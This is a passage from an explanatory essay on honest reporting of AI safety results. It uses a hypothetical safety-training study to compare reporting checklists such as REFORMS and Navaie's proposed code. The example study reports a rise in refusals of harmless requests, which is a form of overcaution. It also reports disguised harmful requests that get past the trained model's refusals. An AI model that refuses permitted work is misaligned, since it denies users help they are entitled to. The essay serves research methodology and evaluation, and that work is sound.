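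> We trained one model once, so we do not know how much the results would vary between training runs. Benchmark B was too small to show parity within 2 points, which would take at least 1,300 items. Some of the 42 answers that changed on B might also have changed if we had run the original model twice, but we did not check. One language model judged helpfulness, and we did not compare its scores with people's. We did not send the harmless requests to the original model, so we cannot say how much of the 6.2% refusal rate comes from our training. All requests were single messages in English, and nobody outside the team tried to break the trained model.

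The missing refusal rate for the original model is the most serious of these gaps and the easiest to fill. If the original refuses 6%, the training did almost no harm and the gate was probably unrealistic, but if it refuses 1%, the training made the problem six times worse. The team should run those 500 requests on the original model before publishing and state that the comparison was not in the plan.

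The discussion section can use a distinction from *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. When a method saves one resource, the paper calls the gain "clean" only if no other resource or error rate clearly gets worse, and otherwise calls it a "trade-off". The invented method reduces harmful compliance on A but also lowers the mean helpfulness score, and both intervals exclude zero, so the result is a trade-off. Readers with different uses for the model can reasonably disagree about whether a 5-point drop in harmful compliance is worth a 0.13-point drop in helpfulness.

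### What the REFORMS checklist would catch

Existing checklists would have caught some of the selective abstract's omissions. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items that researchers should report when they use machine learning to support a scientific claim. Its 19 authors, from fields including computer science, sociology and health research, chose the items by consensus. A journal version appeared in Science Advances in 2024, according to the *REFORMS* website.

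The checklist does not formally apply to the invented study. It covers research that uses a model's performance to answer a scientific question, such as whether data can predict children's life outcomes. It excludes work on improving machine-learning methods, "such as a typical NeurIPS paper" (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference). Kapoor and colleagues add that parts of it could still be valuable for such work, and several items fit the invented study well. Under these items, researchers should describe all the models they trained and how they selected the ones they report, which would reveal whether they had picked the best of many. They should also justify their baselines, list every metric they used, give uncertainty estimates, and name the contexts where they do not expect the findings to hold.

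A team following the checklist would report the mean helpfulness score under the item on metrics and the interval for benchmark B under the item on uncertainty. But no item mentions null results, equivalence margins or gates, so the team could complete the checklist without disclosing that the model had failed a limit set in advance. Kapoor and colleagues intend the checklist to supplement requirements such as preregistration, which would cover that gap if the field had them.

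A complete paper can also draw the wrong conclusion. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reporting rigor, which concerns whether researchers communicate their findings clearly, from interpretative rigor, which concerns whether the evidence supports their inferences. If the team printed the full results table but kept the selective abstract, the table would meet the first standard, but the abstract's claim of "on par" would fail the second. A reviewer can check a table against a list, but has to compare the abstract with the table to find claims that go too far.

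Zhu and Zhang point out a different gap. Checklists cover model versions, settings and code, but none that they reviewed, including REFORMS, covers the stability of the measuring instrument. To check the judge's stability in the invented study, the team would have to score the 400 pairs of answers at least twice, because a mean change of 0.13 points could be hard to interpret if the judge's scores for the same answers shift by more than that on average from one day to the next.

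### A code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) comes closest to what the invented results require. It proposes eight principles for AI safety research. Navaie argues that a safety claim concerns what a system will not do, even in rare or hostile conditions, so the usual practice of reporting good averages is inadequate. Reviewers would score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. To score 2 for complete reporting, authors must report failures and null results alongside successes and name their primary outcomes in advance. Another principle requires the strength of each claim to match its quantified support.

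| What the invented study must report | REFORMS | Navaie's code |
|---|---|---|
| The unresolved result on benchmark B | Uncertainty estimates, but no item on null results | Required |
| A margin for any claim of parity | No item | Not named, though claims must match their support |
| Both summaries of helpfulness | Required, as metrics used | Required, as part of reporting all results |
| The failed gate | No item | Required as a failure, though gates are not named |
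| An independent check of the main result | No item, though the code and data should allow one | Required for stronger safety claims |

The requirements get stricter as more depends on the claim. Exploratory work needs little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties. An empirical claim meant to guide further research, such as the one in the complete abstract, needs an analysis plan, full reporting and materials for replication. If the team claimed that its method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, it would need an independent replication or an adversarial test by outsiders. A claim used to justify releasing the model would have to meet all eight principles.

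Navaie preregistered a study of how far current papers are from this standard, with two people coding each of at least 30 papers. So far only a pilot of ten papers has results.

| Practice | Share of ten papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed remaining risks or uncertainty | 90% | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Reported worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Met the standard for transparency | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
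| Met the standard for complete reporting | 10% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Cited an independent check of the main claim | 0% | 0% to 27.8% |

The gap between 90% and 10% is the most interesting result for authors with mixed findings, because it suggests that papers often include a limitations section in place of the missing results. A paper with the selective abstract could easily include a thoughtful paragraph about uncertainty too.

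Ten papers cannot support much more than that. Navaie classified all of them alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would agree, and having proposed the code, Navaie has an interest in finding that the field needs it. Navaie acknowledges the first problem and calls the figures indicative, but argues that even with some undercounting, the upper limit of 27.8% shows that independent checks cannot be common. That interval accounts only for chance in which papers were chosen, not for mistakes in classifying them. If Navaie had overlooked a check in one of the ten, the result would be 10% and the upper limit 40.4%.

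A separate audit by Navaie of eight influential papers has a clearer result on complete reporting, but the papers were not a random sample. Full reporting, which in this audit also covered conflicts of interest and record-keeping, scored zero in all four groups of papers. Navaie writes that two other principles, uncertainty accounting and independent verification, scored near zero in every group. That matches the paper's table for uncertainty, but verification scored 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups. The abstract also gives the agreement between coders (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect) but leaves out that it comes from three papers. These are small slips in a paper that is otherwise frank about its limits, but they show how easily a summary can depart from the results, even when the author is writing about that problem.

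### The cost in space and effort

Space is a weak excuse for leaving results out, since the two abstracts are equally long and the results table has five rows. The item-by-item outcomes belong in a file released with the paper. Promising to send them on request is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues cite a check of 1,792 biomedical papers containing such a promise, and for 93% of them the data were not shared.

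Better measurement takes more work. The invented team would need at least 800 more items to test parity on benchmark B, and writing that many good disguised requests could take longer than the rest of the evaluation. The team can reasonably decide not to write them as long as it drops the claim of parity. Navaie also counts the time needed for documentation, independent verification and reviews of sensitive material as a burden, and therefore limits the heaviest duties to claims that affect deployment.

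### What reviewers reward

A team that submits the complete abstract may lose to a rival that submits the selective one. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their negative results as an informal post because they did not think the material suited a paper. The forum's editors promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results, but promotion on a forum helps a career less than a conference paper does. Still, ICML, another leading conference, accepted a largely negative study of the same method by Kantamneni and colleagues.

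Navaie describes this as a coordination problem, because a laboratory that adopts strict reporting alone looks worse than its competitors. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by requiring full reporting for acceptance. Funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

There is some evidence that such rules work. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a study of CONSORT, a checklist for medical trials, which found more complete reporting on 22 items. In machine learning, Kapoor and colleagues write that about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 included code and data, and that the figure rose to over 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. Other pressures may have contributed to that rise. Spin is also harder to check than the presence of code, which a reviewer can see at a glance.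 A conference could start by requiring the abstract to give the result for the primary outcome and for every preset gate, a rule that is just as easy to check and that the selective abstract would fail.

Authors may also learn to satisfy a checklist without changing what they do. Navaie proposes random audits of accepted papers and a lottery that selects some safety claims for independent testing, so that authors cannot predict which claims will be checked. Checking every paper this way would be expensive, but checking a small random sample could still deter careless or dishonest reporting.

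### Sensitive detail

The 20 newly broken answers on benchmark B may contain instructions that the team should not publish. Navaie's code has four levels of disclosure for such material: full publication, publication with parts removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. The team could publish a file with only an item number and the two outcomes for each request, so that anyone could recalculate the interval, and give the text of the requests to vetted researchers. STREAM, the reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, would be a better guide if the requests concerned biological or chemical weapons.

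A team with disappointing results could easily justify withholding them by calling them too dangerous to publish. Under Navaie's proposal, a committee that includes an independent safety reviewer would have to identify who could misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A public log would record what kind of material was withheld and who approved the decision. Outsiders could challenge the decision before a second committee, with at least half its members new.

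The failed gate needs no such procedure, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that a model refused 31 of 500 harmless requests. The result on benchmark B is less clear-cut. Attackers would learn from it that the training does little against disguised requests, but they could find that out for themselves in an afternoon.
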